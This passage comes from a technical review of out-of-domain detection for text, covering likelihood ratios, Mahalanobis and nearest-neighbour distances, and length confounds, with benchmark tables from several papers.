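Gangal and colleagues extended the method to language. Earlier tests mostly held back some classes of an existing dataset and treated them as out-of-domain, but Gangal and colleagues wanted out-of-domain sentences written for the purpose. Their dataset, ROSTD, has about 4,600 of them. The in-domain sentences are requests to a digital assistant about matters such as alarms and the weather. Annotators saw examples of every kind of request and then wrote sensible English sentences that fitted none of them, such as "fix a pot of coffee". Two other annotators checked each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The second dataset, SNIPS, contains seven kinds of request. For this one, they held back some classes and averaged the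 results over five random choices of which to keep. Sentences in both datasets average just under 7 words.

Both models were LSTMs, and the background model was trained on sentences with half the words replaced at random. In a second series of tests, a generative classifier replaced the in-domain model. The classifier learns a separate distribution for each class of request and sums them, weighted by class frequency, so its training data needs class labels. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

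| In-domain model | Replacement words drawn | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no ratio, likelihood only | 0.9542 | 0.8172 |
| Plain | uniformly | 0.9471 | 0.9002 |
| Plain | by frequency | 0.9362 | 0.9397 |
| Plain | by square root of frequency | 0.9635 | 0.9266 |
| With class labels | no ratio, likelihood only | 0.9742 | 0.8517 |
| With class labels | uniformly | 0.9767 | 0.9235 |
| With class labels | by frequency | 0.9787 | 0.9579 |
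| With class labels | by square root of frequency | 0.9822 | 0.9415 |

The likelihood ratio did not always outperform the corresponding likelihood in the experiments by Gangal and colleagues, although they write that it did. With the plain model on ROSTD, two of the three kinds of noise lowered the AUROC. All three raised the false positive rate at 95% detection, from 18.9% for the likelihood to between 20.1% and 42.2%, though the smallest increase is well within the variation between runs. The ratio did always do better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the texts with the highest scores. So it probably moved many out-of-domain sentences to the very top of the ranking while pushing some others down among the in-domain ones.

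Gangal and colleagues repeated the ROSTD tests after merging the 12 classes of request into 3. This should not have affected the plain models, which don't use class labels, but the AUROC with frequency noise was 0.9493 instead of 0.9362, still below the likelihood's 0.9520 in the repeated tests. Differences of a percentage point between rows of the table therefore deserve little weight. The 12-point gain on SNIPS with the same noise is much too large to dismiss in this way, although the choice of held-out classes also made a big difference there.

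The type of noise that helped most on SNIPS hurt most on ROSTD, and a developer without out-of-domain examples cannot tell in advance whether it will help or hurt. Square-root noise is the safer choice because it gave a higher AUROC than the likelihood on both datasets, with and without class labels.

These AUROCs are high for sentences of 7 words, probably because a request for coffee and a request for an alarm differ in almost every important word. If scores in both classes are roughly normal with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.9635 means the class averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If words are also independent, this separation grows with the square root of sentence length, so the averages for a single word are nearly one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.774 in the earlier example with drifts of 1 and 3.32 bits.

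### GPT-2 as the general model

Training a background model on damaged text became less attractive once pretrained language models were freely available. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) evaluated several detectors that use language-model likelihoods and proposed a method that combines clustering with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar texts close together and different texts far apart. One of their baselines was the ratio between a text's likelihoods under GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and under a version fine-tuned on the domain. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ratio performed worse than the contrastive method.

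Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, built the in-domain model from the same general model, GPT-2, without changing its weights. They trained a prefix, a set of numerical vectors inserted in front of the text at every layer of the network. GPT-2 with the prefix is the in-domain model, and GPT-2 without it is the general model. A provider with many domains needs to store only about 10 million numbers for each domain, compared with 124 million for a fully fine-tuned copy.

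The benchmark experiments test likelihood ratios on two pairs of datasets. The first pair comes from CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant. Requests that match one of its 150 intents are in-domain, and 1,000 test requests that match none of them are out-of-domain. The second pair uses IMDB film reviews as in-domain text and Yelp business reviews as out-of-domain text. Numbers in brackets are FPR95, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%.

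| Detector | CLINC150 | IMDB against Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.907 (32.3%) | 0.889 (41.7%) |
| LSTM ratio with word noise | 0.902 (37.1%) | 0.908 (40.5%) |
| GPT-2 ratio with and without prefix | 0.928 (27.8%) | 0.993 (2.8%) |
| Distance between BERT's internal vectors, using class labels | 0.974 (10.5%) | 0.970 (11.7%) |

The first row is a useful baseline for the ratio because perplexity is already an average over tokens. Adding a general model improved on that baseline by only about 2 percentage points on CLINC150, but by 10 on the reviews. However, the ratio for the reviews is a total over the whole review, so if film reviews and business reviews differ in length, that difference could help separate them in a way that per-token perplexity does not capture.

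Ouyang and colleagues also argue that the probabilities of all texts sum to 1, so a prefix that raises the probability of in-domain text must lower the probability of out-of-domain text. This is true of out-of-domain text as a whole, but not necessarily of the particular texts that reach a detector, since the lost probability could all come from other texts. A prefix trained on film reviews might well raise the probability of restaurant reviews a little, as both are full of praise and complaint. Their detector can still work in such cases, because it rejects any text whose probability the prefix doesn't raise enough.

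When the detector missed an out-of-domain request on CLINC150, the first two words were often the cause. About 6% of in-domain requests and nearly 7% of out-of-domain ones begin with "can you", and "what is" and "tell me" are also common in both. The trained prefix makes the model assign these openings a higher probability, which lowers the log-likelihood ratio of any request that begins with them. Because the model reads from left to right, the probability it assigns to "can you" doesn't change when the rest of the request turns out to be about something else. In a short request, the remaining words may be too few to offset the effect of the opening.

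A better proxy for outside text helped more than class labels did. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate prefix for each of the 150 intents and scored each request with the best-fitting one, the AUROC on CLINC150 rose from 0.928 to 0.943. When they instead replaced plain GPT-2 with a second prefix trained on 250 outside requests, the AUROC rose to 0.954. Those 250 requests came from the same benchmark as the test requests, so this method used advance information about the outside text in the test. All the figures in the table reflect some such information, because Ouyang and colleagues chose every method's settings by its AUROC on a validation set that included outside text.

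### Larger models on near-OOD text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on in-domain text without class labels and selected the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. They also re-ran earlier methods on their own data split, so the rows of the next table are comparable. On SNIPS, the out-of-domain text consists of requests about the weather and restaurant bookings.

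| Detector | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangal and colleagues' method | 0.981 | 0.955 | 0.883 |
| Jin and colleagues' contrastive method | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Llama-7B likelihood | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Llama-7B ratio | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Mistral-7B ratio | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Llama-13B ratio | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Method that uses class labels | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

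The ratio beat every other method that doesn't use labels. On SNIPS it also beat the one method that does, a detector by Podolskiy and colleagues that measures distances between a model's internal vectors. On CLINC150 the detector with labels did much better, with an FPR95 of 9% compared with 38% for the Llama-7B ratio. Zhang and colleagues think this is due to the number of classes, since labels for 150 classes carry much more information about where the domain ends than labels for the 5 that remain in SNIPS. This is plausible because the in-domain model has to spread its probability over all 150 kinds of request, and it can assign a fairly high probability to a new request that falls between them.

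Zhang and colleagues say the ratio overtakes contrastive learning as models get larger, and that Jin and colleagues' baseline lost because GPT-2 is very small by today's standards. The evidence for this is thin. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters left the Llama ratio's AUROC unchanged on ROSTD, raised it by 0.002 on SNIPS and lowered it by 0.002 on CLINC150. Ouyang and colleagues' GPT-2 ratio, from a model with 124 million parameters, scored 0.928 on CLINC150, higher than any of the Llama or Mistral ratios. The two papers may have split the data differently, and Ouyang and colleagues had outside examples for tuning, so this doesn't prove that the smaller model is as good. A GPT-2 ratio on Zhang and colleagues' split would have settled the matter, but their table doesn't include one. None of these experiments used a model newer than 2023.

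It is unclear which model produced the likelihood row. Zhang and colleagues define this baseline with the symbol they use for the pretrained model. Taken literally, the baseline is p(x), from a model that has not been trained on the in-domain data, and the fair comparison for the ratio would be the fine-tuned model's q(x). But they may have meant q(x), since the same symbol stands for a model of the in-domain data earlier in the paper. The near-OOD results fit that reading. A model without in-domain training seems unlikely to reach 0.960 on ROSTD, unless the in-domain and out-of-domain requests also differ in something incidental, such as length.

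### An AUROC of 0.008

For far-OOD text, Zhang and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups, as the in-domain data and paired it with several unrelated datasets. These are the results for Llama-7B on six of them.

| Outside text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| RTE, pairs of short passages | 0.063 | 1.000 |
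| MNLI, pairs of sentences | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| NewsCategory, short news items | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| SST-2, single sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K, image captions | 0.002 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed: the sentence from a film review had a higher probability than the newsgroup post in more than 99% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues present this as the language version of the likelihood paradox and attribute it to the newsgroup posts being much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE.

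Length can affect a text's likelihood far more than predictability does, as a hypothetical example shows. A 400-token post at 3 bits per token has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. A 20-token sentence at 6 bits per token is harder to predict per token, but its probability is much higher, at 2⁻¹²⁰. It would need more than 60 bits per token to be less probable than the post, while assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary gives only about 15. On this test, the likelihood is effectively a count of tokens, and it would be about equally low under the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

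This differs from the paradox that Nalisnick and colleagues found in images. Their images all had the same number of dimensions, so the house numbers were easier to predict per dimension, and dividing by the number of dimensions could not have changed the ranking. With the newsgroup posts, dividing by the number of tokens might change the ranking a great deal, but Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline. Their results therefore support the conclusion that the total likelihood is useless on texts of very different lengths, but they don't show how much a general model adds once length is controlled for. On CLINC150, the total likelihood of Llama-7B scored 0.821 and the perplexity of Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 0.907. The experiments differ in more than the averaging, but the comparison suggests that some of the ratio's lead over the likelihood comes from using a weak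 baseline.

A reversed ranking is also informative, because rejecting the *more* probable text would give an AUROC of 0.992 on SST-2. If the likelihood depends only on the number of tokens, a detector that rejected short texts regardless of their content would get the same AUROC.

The ratio's perfect scores are open to the same doubt, because the ratio is also a total over tokens. Suppose that fine-tuning on newsgroup posts improved the prediction of all English text by 0.2 bits per token, and so taught the model nothing that distinguishes the posts from other text. A 400-token post would then score −80 bits and a 20-token sentence −4 bits, and the ratio would separate them perfectly by length alone. This is an inference from the drift formula, and no one has shown that it happened here. Fine-tuning surely does teach a model things that are specific to newsgroups, but a score of 1.000 against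 captions and single sentences could result from either that learning or the difference in length.

The IMDB result is better evidence. The reviews are long, and the likelihood alone ranked them in the right order more often than not, so they can't have been much shorter than the posts overall. The likelihood ratio again reached 1.000, or 0.999 with Mistral. The test is still easy by design, because the reviews and posts differ in topic, writers and layout.

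### Spam and the choice of proxy

Spam filtering is a more practical application. The domain is legitimate mail, and email providers have plenty of it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on the legitimate messages in four collections and tested whether the likelihood ratio could identify the spam. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the general model, using spam.

| Collection | Likelihood, no spam data | Ratio, no spam data | Ratio, general model tuned on spam |
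|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam (email) | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron (email) | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS Spam Collection (text messages) | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

On text messages, the plain likelihood did much better than the ratio. Llama-13B did worse still, with 0.957 for the likelihood and 0.810 for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spammers misspelling words on purpose to get past filters, which makes their messages unlike the normal human language that a pretrained model represents. They give a similar reason for SpamAssassin, where messages contain a lot of technical header data.

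The drift formula shows why this would hurt the ratio in particular. Both models give a low probability to a word such as "fr3e". If the general model gives it 2⁻²⁴ and the in-domain model 2⁻²⁵, the word adds 25 bits to a likelihood detector's evidence for rejection but only 1 bit to the log-likelihood ratio. The subtraction therefore protects the misspelled advertisement from rejection, as it does the methotrexate sentence.

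Length could also have played a part. If spam messages tend to be longer than messages between friends, total likelihood will rank them as less probable for that reason alone, which is the correct order here because spam is the out-of-domain class. The same effect would then explain both the near-perfect performance of the likelihood on SMS and its failure on SST-2, where the out-of-domain texts are shorter. Zhang and colleagues don't examine this, but a per-token score on the same messages would test it.

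The last column shows that the weaker result on SMS came from the general model, not the ratio itself. When the general model is trained on data that includes spam, misspellings again count as evidence of spam, and the AUROC rises from 0.866 to 1.000. But the detector has then learned from examples of both classes, as an ordinary spam filter does. A support vector machine, a much older classifier that needs much less compute, reached 0.997 on the same text messages with the same information. The ratio with no spam data is more interesting for anyone who cannot collect examples of what they want to keep out, and its results range from excellent on Enron to mediocre on SMS.

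### Four ratios for questions and answers

The last of Zhang and colleagues' experiments is the closest to the medical chatbot. They took versions of Llama 2 that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine, and tried to detect questions from outside each speciality. The fine-tuned model first writes an answer. With u for the question and a for the answer, there are then four possible scores:

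- question: log₂ [ p(u) / q(u) ]
- answer: log₂ [ p(a) / q(a) ], where both models read the answer without the question
- pair: log₂ [ p(u, a) / q(u, a) ]
- answer given question: log₂ [ p(a | u) / q(a | u) ]

The pair score is the sum of the question score and the score of the answer given the question, by the definition of conditional probability. The outside questions came from SQuAD 2.0 (questions about encyclopedia passages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). These AUROCs are for the models with 7 billion parameters. The mathematics and law rows make up the paper's main table, and the medicine rows are from its appendix.

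| Domain | Outside questions | Question | Answer | Pair | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.2139 | 0.6384 | 0.6527 | 0.7385 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | BoolQ | 0.1303 | 0.6135 | 0.6361 | 0.7507 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | PIQA | 0.9681 | 0.9206 | 0.9873 | 0.9876 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.2463 | 0.9082 | 0.2048 | 0.3915 |
| Law (CaseHOLD) | BoolQ | 0.3869 | 0.8878 | 0.2692 | 0.1307 |
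| Law (CaseHOLD) | PIQA | 0.9241 | 0.9917 | 0.8539 | 0.0045 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.9024 | 0.7939 | 0.8967 | 0.5756 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | BoolQ | 0.9266 | 0.8009 | 0.9066 | 0.3515 |
| Medicine (PubMedQA) | PIQA | 0.9998 | 0.8606 | 0.9995 | 0.2471 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the answer score consistently outperforms the others and is always above 0.5. It is the only score above 0.5 on all six dataset pairs in the main table, but it outperforms the others only in law. The score of the answer given the question was best on all three mathematics pairs, and the question score was best in medicine. In the appendix, the answer score also falls just below chance once, at 0.4958, for the larger mathematics model with the grade-school problems of GSM8K as the domain and SQuAD as the outside text. Overall, the answer score appears the least likely to fail badly. On mathematics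 against BoolQ, however, it still puts nearly four in ten pairs of texts in the wrong order, so a provider could hardly rely on it to refuse questions.

For the medical chatbot, the table supports the simplest option, which is to score only the question. On the mathematics model, the same method would have produced a detector that mostly rejects mathematics, and a provider without out-of-domain questions to test on would have had no warning of this.

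### Why some ratios rank in the wrong order

The likelihood's reversals on newsgroup posts come from text length. The reversals in the table of questions and answers might have a related cause, since those scores are also totals. What follows is inference, because Zhang and colleagues report neither the drifts nor the length-normalised ratios.

When both drifts have the same sign, text length can determine the order of the scores even if the per-token drifts are in the right order. Suppose the mathematics model predicts mathematical questions 0.1 bits per token worse than the model it came from, and general questions 0.2 bits per token worse. A 60-token mathematical question then scores 6 bits and a 10-token general question scores 2 bits, so the mathematical question looks more out-of-domain even though its score per token is lower.

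A model fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems could predict mathematical questions worse than before. If its training rewarded only the prediction of solutions, nothing would have kept its predictions of questions from getting worse. The lengths of the questions are also consistent with this explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the question from GSM8K has 52 words, the one from BoolQ has 8 and the one from SQuAD has 5. With GSM8K as the domain, the question score against BoolQ was 0.0538 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which is close to what ranking the questions by length would give.

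The question score, however, detected PIQA almost perfectly in all three domains, so either its texts were long or the fine-tuned models predicted them much worse than the others. Length can at most be part of the explanation.

Mathematically, the score of the answer given the question should drift in the same direction for in-domain and out-of-domain questions. In Emde and colleagues' detector, the general model writes the reply, so the expected contribution of each token is never negative. Here the fine-tuned model writes the answer, and the same argument, with the same assumption about sampling, shows that the expected contribution is never positive. The expected score therefore starts at zero and can only go down as the answer gets longer, whether someone asks the law model about contracts or about removing a stain. At most about one answer in a thousand scores 10 bits or more, so any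 useful decision boundary has to be well below that.

The ranking then depends on which class has the longer answers and on how much the two models disagree at each token. The mathematics model was trained to write out solutions step by step, in a style unlike that of the original Llama 2, so the scores of its in-domain answers should fall quickly. Its answer to one SQuAD question repeats a single sentence about Isaac's daughter. Further repetitions soon add almost nothing to the score, so it stays near zero while the scores of the mathematical answers keep falling. This would rank out-of-domain questions highest, as intended, which is consistent with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.99.

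The law model would show the opposite if it answered legal questions briefly and household questions at length. Every extra sentence about the stain would lower the score and make the question look more like law. If nearly all the household answers were longer than nearly all the legal ones, one would expect an AUROC of about 0.0045. Counting the tokens in the answers would be enough to check this.

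Dividing by length might correct such a ranking, but not reliably. It removes the effect of longer answers and leaves the disagreement per token, which measures how much fine-tuning changed the way the model answers a particular question. Fine-tuning may not have changed legal answers more than household ones. The answer score partly avoids this problem because both models score the answer without the question. The argument about the sign then no longer applies, since the fine-tuned model did not draw the answer from the probabilities used to score it. A legal model can therefore assign low probability to an answer about stains.

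## Comparison with other detectors and tests that control for length

The main alternatives to the likelihood ratio are detectors that ignore token probabilities and measure how far a text's vector lies from the vectors of in-domain examples. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, before it predicts anything, and texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a detector of this kind that used class labels performed clearly better than the likelihood ratio on CLINC150 and slightly worse on SNIPS.

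### Distance from in-domain examples

The detector that Podolskiy and colleagues applied to text in 2021 uses the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of the data:

distance(x) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the text's vector, μ_c is the average vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula takes each coordinate's deviation from the average in standard deviations, squares it, and adds up the results. A text that is 2 standard deviations from the average in one coordinate and 1 in another has a distance of 4 + 1 = 5. Without class labels, the detector uses a single average for the whole domain.

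A nearest-neighbour detector scales every vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the text to its k-th closest training example, so it needs no averages. This suits a domain made of separate clusters, such as cardiology reports and questions about skin creams, whose common average may lie in the empty space between them.

Neither distance is a sum over tokens, so neither grows with text length as the log-likelihood ratio does, but length can still affect them. If a text's vector is the average of its token vectors, an average over 5 tokens varies more than an average over 500. Short in-domain texts then tend to lie farther from the centre of the domain, and a single threshold rejects too many of them.

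### A ratio in feature space

Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, object that both distances depend only on the in-domain distribution. If the vectors of a class follow a normal distribution, the negative logarithm of their density is a constant plus half the Mahalanobis distance (or 0.72 times the distance if the logarithm is in bits). For nearest neighbours, the density around a text is roughly the share of training examples within the distance r, divided by the volume they occupy. In m dimensions that volume grows as r to the power m − 1, so a large r means a low density. A threshold on either distance is therefore a threshold on in-domain density, and using such a threshold implicitly treats out-of-domain text as uniformly distributed. Zhang and Wischik had made the same point about likelihoods.

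The FLatS detector subtracts a second distance:

score(x) = r_in(x) − α · r_aux(x)

where r_in is the distance to the tenth-nearest in-domain example and r_aux is the distance to the tenth-nearest text from Wikipedia, which serves as the OOD proxy. Lin and Gu set α to 0.5 after trying five values. They tested the score on requests to assistants, using RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, which they fine-tuned on the in-domain class labels. The table gives the AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets. Classifier confidence is the probability that the fine-tuned classifier gives to its preferred label.

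| Detector | CLINC150 | ROSTD | Banking77 | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.957 (19.1%) | 0.754 (51.2%) | 0.834 (56.2%) | 0.792 (56.2%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.976 (12.3%) | 0.997 (1.1%) | 0.926 (41.5%) | 0.943 (13.8%) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.975 (13.5%) | 0.997 (0.7%) | 0.927 (42.0%) | 0.944 (13.4%) |
| FLatS | 0.978 (9.9%) | 0.998 (0.2%) | 0.939 (40.0%) | 0.980 (9.6%) |

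The second distance lowered the average FPR95 from 17.4% for nearest neighbours to 14.9%. It helped least on ROSTD, where there was little room for improvement, and on Banking77, where the outside requests are also questions from bank customers. Wikipedia contains few sentences that resemble customers' questions about cards, so it is probably a poor proxy for that kind of outside text.

The FLatS score is only loosely a likelihood ratio. Under Lin and Gu's density estimate, the logarithm of the ratio would be (m − 1) · log₂ (r_in / r_aux) plus a constant, so it depends on the quotient of the two distances, whereas FLatS uses a weighted difference. The quotient and the score can rank texts differently. A text at a distance of 0.1 from both collections has a quotient of 1 and a FLatS score of 0.05. A text at 0.6 from the domain and 0.8 from Wikipedia has a lower quotient, 0.75, but a higher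 FLatS score, 0.2.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used a feature-based score that follows the likelihood ratio before Lin and Gu, who believed theirs was the first. This score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is the distance to a normal distribution fitted to in-domain vectors minus the distance to one fitted to C4, a large collection of web text. Half of that difference is the log ratio of the two normal densities, up to a constant, so the score is a true likelihood ratio if the normal distributions fit.

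### Unfamiliar inputs to a text generator

Ren and colleagues studied models that summarise or translate their input. An obvious score is the perplexity of the model's output, which needs no second model. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles and then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. The perplexity of the summaries ranked CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more in-domain than BBC ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is presumably easy for the model to predict whatever the article is about.

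They also averaged the model's vectors over the input tokens, and separately over the output tokens, and measured how far each average was from in-domain averages. These are the AUROCs for some of their scores.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of output | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
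| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Classifier against web text, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Subtracting the background distance helped most with news from other publishers, the texts closest to the domain. The classifier in the last row, trained to distinguish in-domain vectors from C4 vectors, did even better on CNN and Daily Mail. A classifier did much worse than the ratio in the earlier DNA experiment, but it was trained on artificially mutated sequences instead of real outside data. The advantage of the relative distance is that it placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and dialogues, while the classifier gave near and far texts similar scores. A provider willing to summarise CNN articles but not chat transcripts needs scores that distinguish the two.

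Subtracting a background can also make detection worse. In a test on English-to-French translation, it lowered the AUROC on legal texts from 0.511 to 0.389. Legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. If they resembled the training data more than they resembled the web background, a ratio would rank them as in-domain.

Because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well, Ren and colleagues propose selective generation instead of refusing them all. The system returns an output only when the predicted quality is high. Perplexity predicts quality reasonably well on in-domain inputs, but when the inputs have shifted, combining it with an out-of-domain score works much better than using perplexity alone.

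Familiar inputs and good outputs do not always coincide. *Rainproof* reports that out-of-domain detectors can discard sentences that a model translates well and keep ones that it translates badly. Its own detector is meant for models behind an interface that reveals next-token probabilities but no internal vectors. At each step it compares the whole next-token distribution pᵢ with the uniform distribution u, then averages over the N tokens of the output:

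score(x) = (1/N) · [ D(p₁‖u) + D(p₂‖u) + … + D(p_N‖u) ]

D can be a Rényi divergence, a family that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Rainproof* describes the score as the model's average uncertainty, but as written it is highest when the model is most confident, because a confident distribution is far from uniform. Anyone using the score first needs to determine whether high or low values indicate unfamiliar text. A second version averages the distributions themselves over the output and finds the closest match among in-domain reference texts.

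### AP-OOD and the state of distance detectors in 2026

Averaging a text's token vectors can discard the evidence that the text is unusual. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two-token texts. In-domain texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while out-of-domain texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate the two kinds of text.

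Their detector, AP-OOD (2026), starts by writing the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions w₁, w₂, … in the vector space:

distance = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀ z̄ − wⱼᵀ μ)²

where z̄ is the text's average vector and μ is the average over the training data. AP-OOD replaces both averages with weighted ones, in which a token with vector z has a weight proportional to exp(β · wⱼᵀz). Tokens that point along wⱼ therefore count for more. Training chooses directions that keep in-domain distances small, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero. With β = 0 all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as dimensions the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance again. In the example, a direction near (1, 1) can pick out a token that the out-of-domain texts lack.

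Hofmann and colleagues repeated the BBC summarisation test without giving any detector outside examples. Using the input vectors, AP-OOD wrongly accepted an average of 4.7% of the outside texts when it accepted 95% of BBC articles. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 39.7%, and Deep SVDD, the best earlier method, 27.8%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD cut the false acceptance rate from 74.2% to 12.9%. On translation it was still the best method on average, but it accepted 70.4% of outside sentences even with the output vectors, with an AUROC of 0.774. Ren and colleagues had noted that the translation datasets differ less from one another because the texts are single sentences.

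These results show a large improvement over older distance detectors, but they don't show one over likelihood ratios, because none of the five unsupervised and three supervised detectors in the main comparison is a ratio of two language models. Combining results from different papers would not be a safe substitute, because the same detector can score very differently in each. Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.343 for perplexity on English-to-French translation with information-technology texts as the out-of-domain data, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.913. Both used a base-size Transformer trained on the same translation data, though for very different numbers of steps.

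### Background shift and semantic shift

The best detector also depends on how the outside text differs from the domain. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish shifts in semantic features, which are related to the label a classifier must predict, from shifts in background features, which are not. In a film review, "beautifully" indicates a positive opinion, whereas "movie" only indicates the subject. A change from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift. A new class, such as requests for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system, is mainly a semantic shift.

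Arora and colleagues compared the perplexity of a fine-tuned GPT-2 with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier on 14 pairs of datasets. Neither score is a likelihood ratio. These are six of the AUROCs.

| In-domain text | Out-of-domain text | Main shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes of news | Other classes of news | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of encyclopedia text | Other classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
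| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Passage pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence did better on both semantic pairs, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Bayes' rule explains the difference, because a classifier compares the probability of a text under each label, and background features cancel out since they are by definition equally probable under every label. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than on its own domain, so there was no reason to expect lower confidence. Perplexity depends on every word, so a change in a few meaningful words can have little effect on it. Two semantic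 pairs are not much evidence, but a simulation and an experiment that moved news classes out of the domain in steps supported the same conclusion.

The choice of general model should affect which kind of shift a likelihood ratio detects best. A general model trained on damaged copies of the in-domain text is meant to cancel the background, which should make the ratio better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting new styles. A pretrained general model is unlikely to cancel the domain's style as fully, because fine-tuning teaches the in-domain model the style as well as the topic. These predictions follow from how the scores work, and the experiments of Arora and colleagues do not test them.

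Perplexity failed on repetitive text. When the out-of-domain texts were in-domain examples with "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC was 0.196, so the altered texts usually looked more in-domain than the originals. Repetition should not reverse the total log-likelihood ratio like this, though it does pull the length-normalised ratio towards zero.

### Taking length out of the comparison

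Arora and colleagues used perplexity because they found the total log-likelihood too sensitive to length. With whole IMDB reviews as the in-domain text and single SST-2 sentences as the outside text, the total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0, while perplexity from the same model had an AUROC of 0.969. The newsgroup experiment in which the likelihood scored 0.008 against SST-2 did not include this comparison. Its in-domain data differ, but the outside sentences are the same and the gap in length is similar, so length was very probably the main cause of the low score there too.

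Perplexity also depends on length, because a model has little context for predicting a short sentence. That could have helped it flag the SST-2 sentences. But perplexity still reached 0.979 when the datasets were swapped and the outside texts were longer, so missing context can't explain both results.

An experimenter can control for length by dividing the score by it or by choosing texts so that length does not predict the class. Suppose that 90 of 100 in-domain texts are short and 10 are long, while 10 of 100 outside texts are short and 90 are long. A detector that only distinguishes long from short texts has an AUROC of 0.90, counting ties as half. If the experimenter keeps 10 short and 10 long texts from each class, its AUROC falls to 0.50. The AUROC of a detector that responds to content should fall much less.

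Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, applied this kind of matching to scores based on a model's internal vectors. The domains were harmless chat messages, benign prompts, ordinary tweets and ordinary text messages, and the outside texts were toxic messages, jailbreak prompts, hate speech and spam. For most tests, Saghir sorted the texts into ten bands by token count and drew equal numbers from both classes in each band. Saghir then computed the AUROC over all the retained texts together and averaged it over five random draws. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen3-0.6B before and after matching.

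| Score | Spam | Jailbreak prompts | Toxic chat | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED-1C | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.561 → 0.573 |
| Input-D²H | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.551 → 0.514 |
| Input-TV | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.395 → 0.415 |
| Trajectory radius | 0.828 → 0.848 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.419 → 0.420 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

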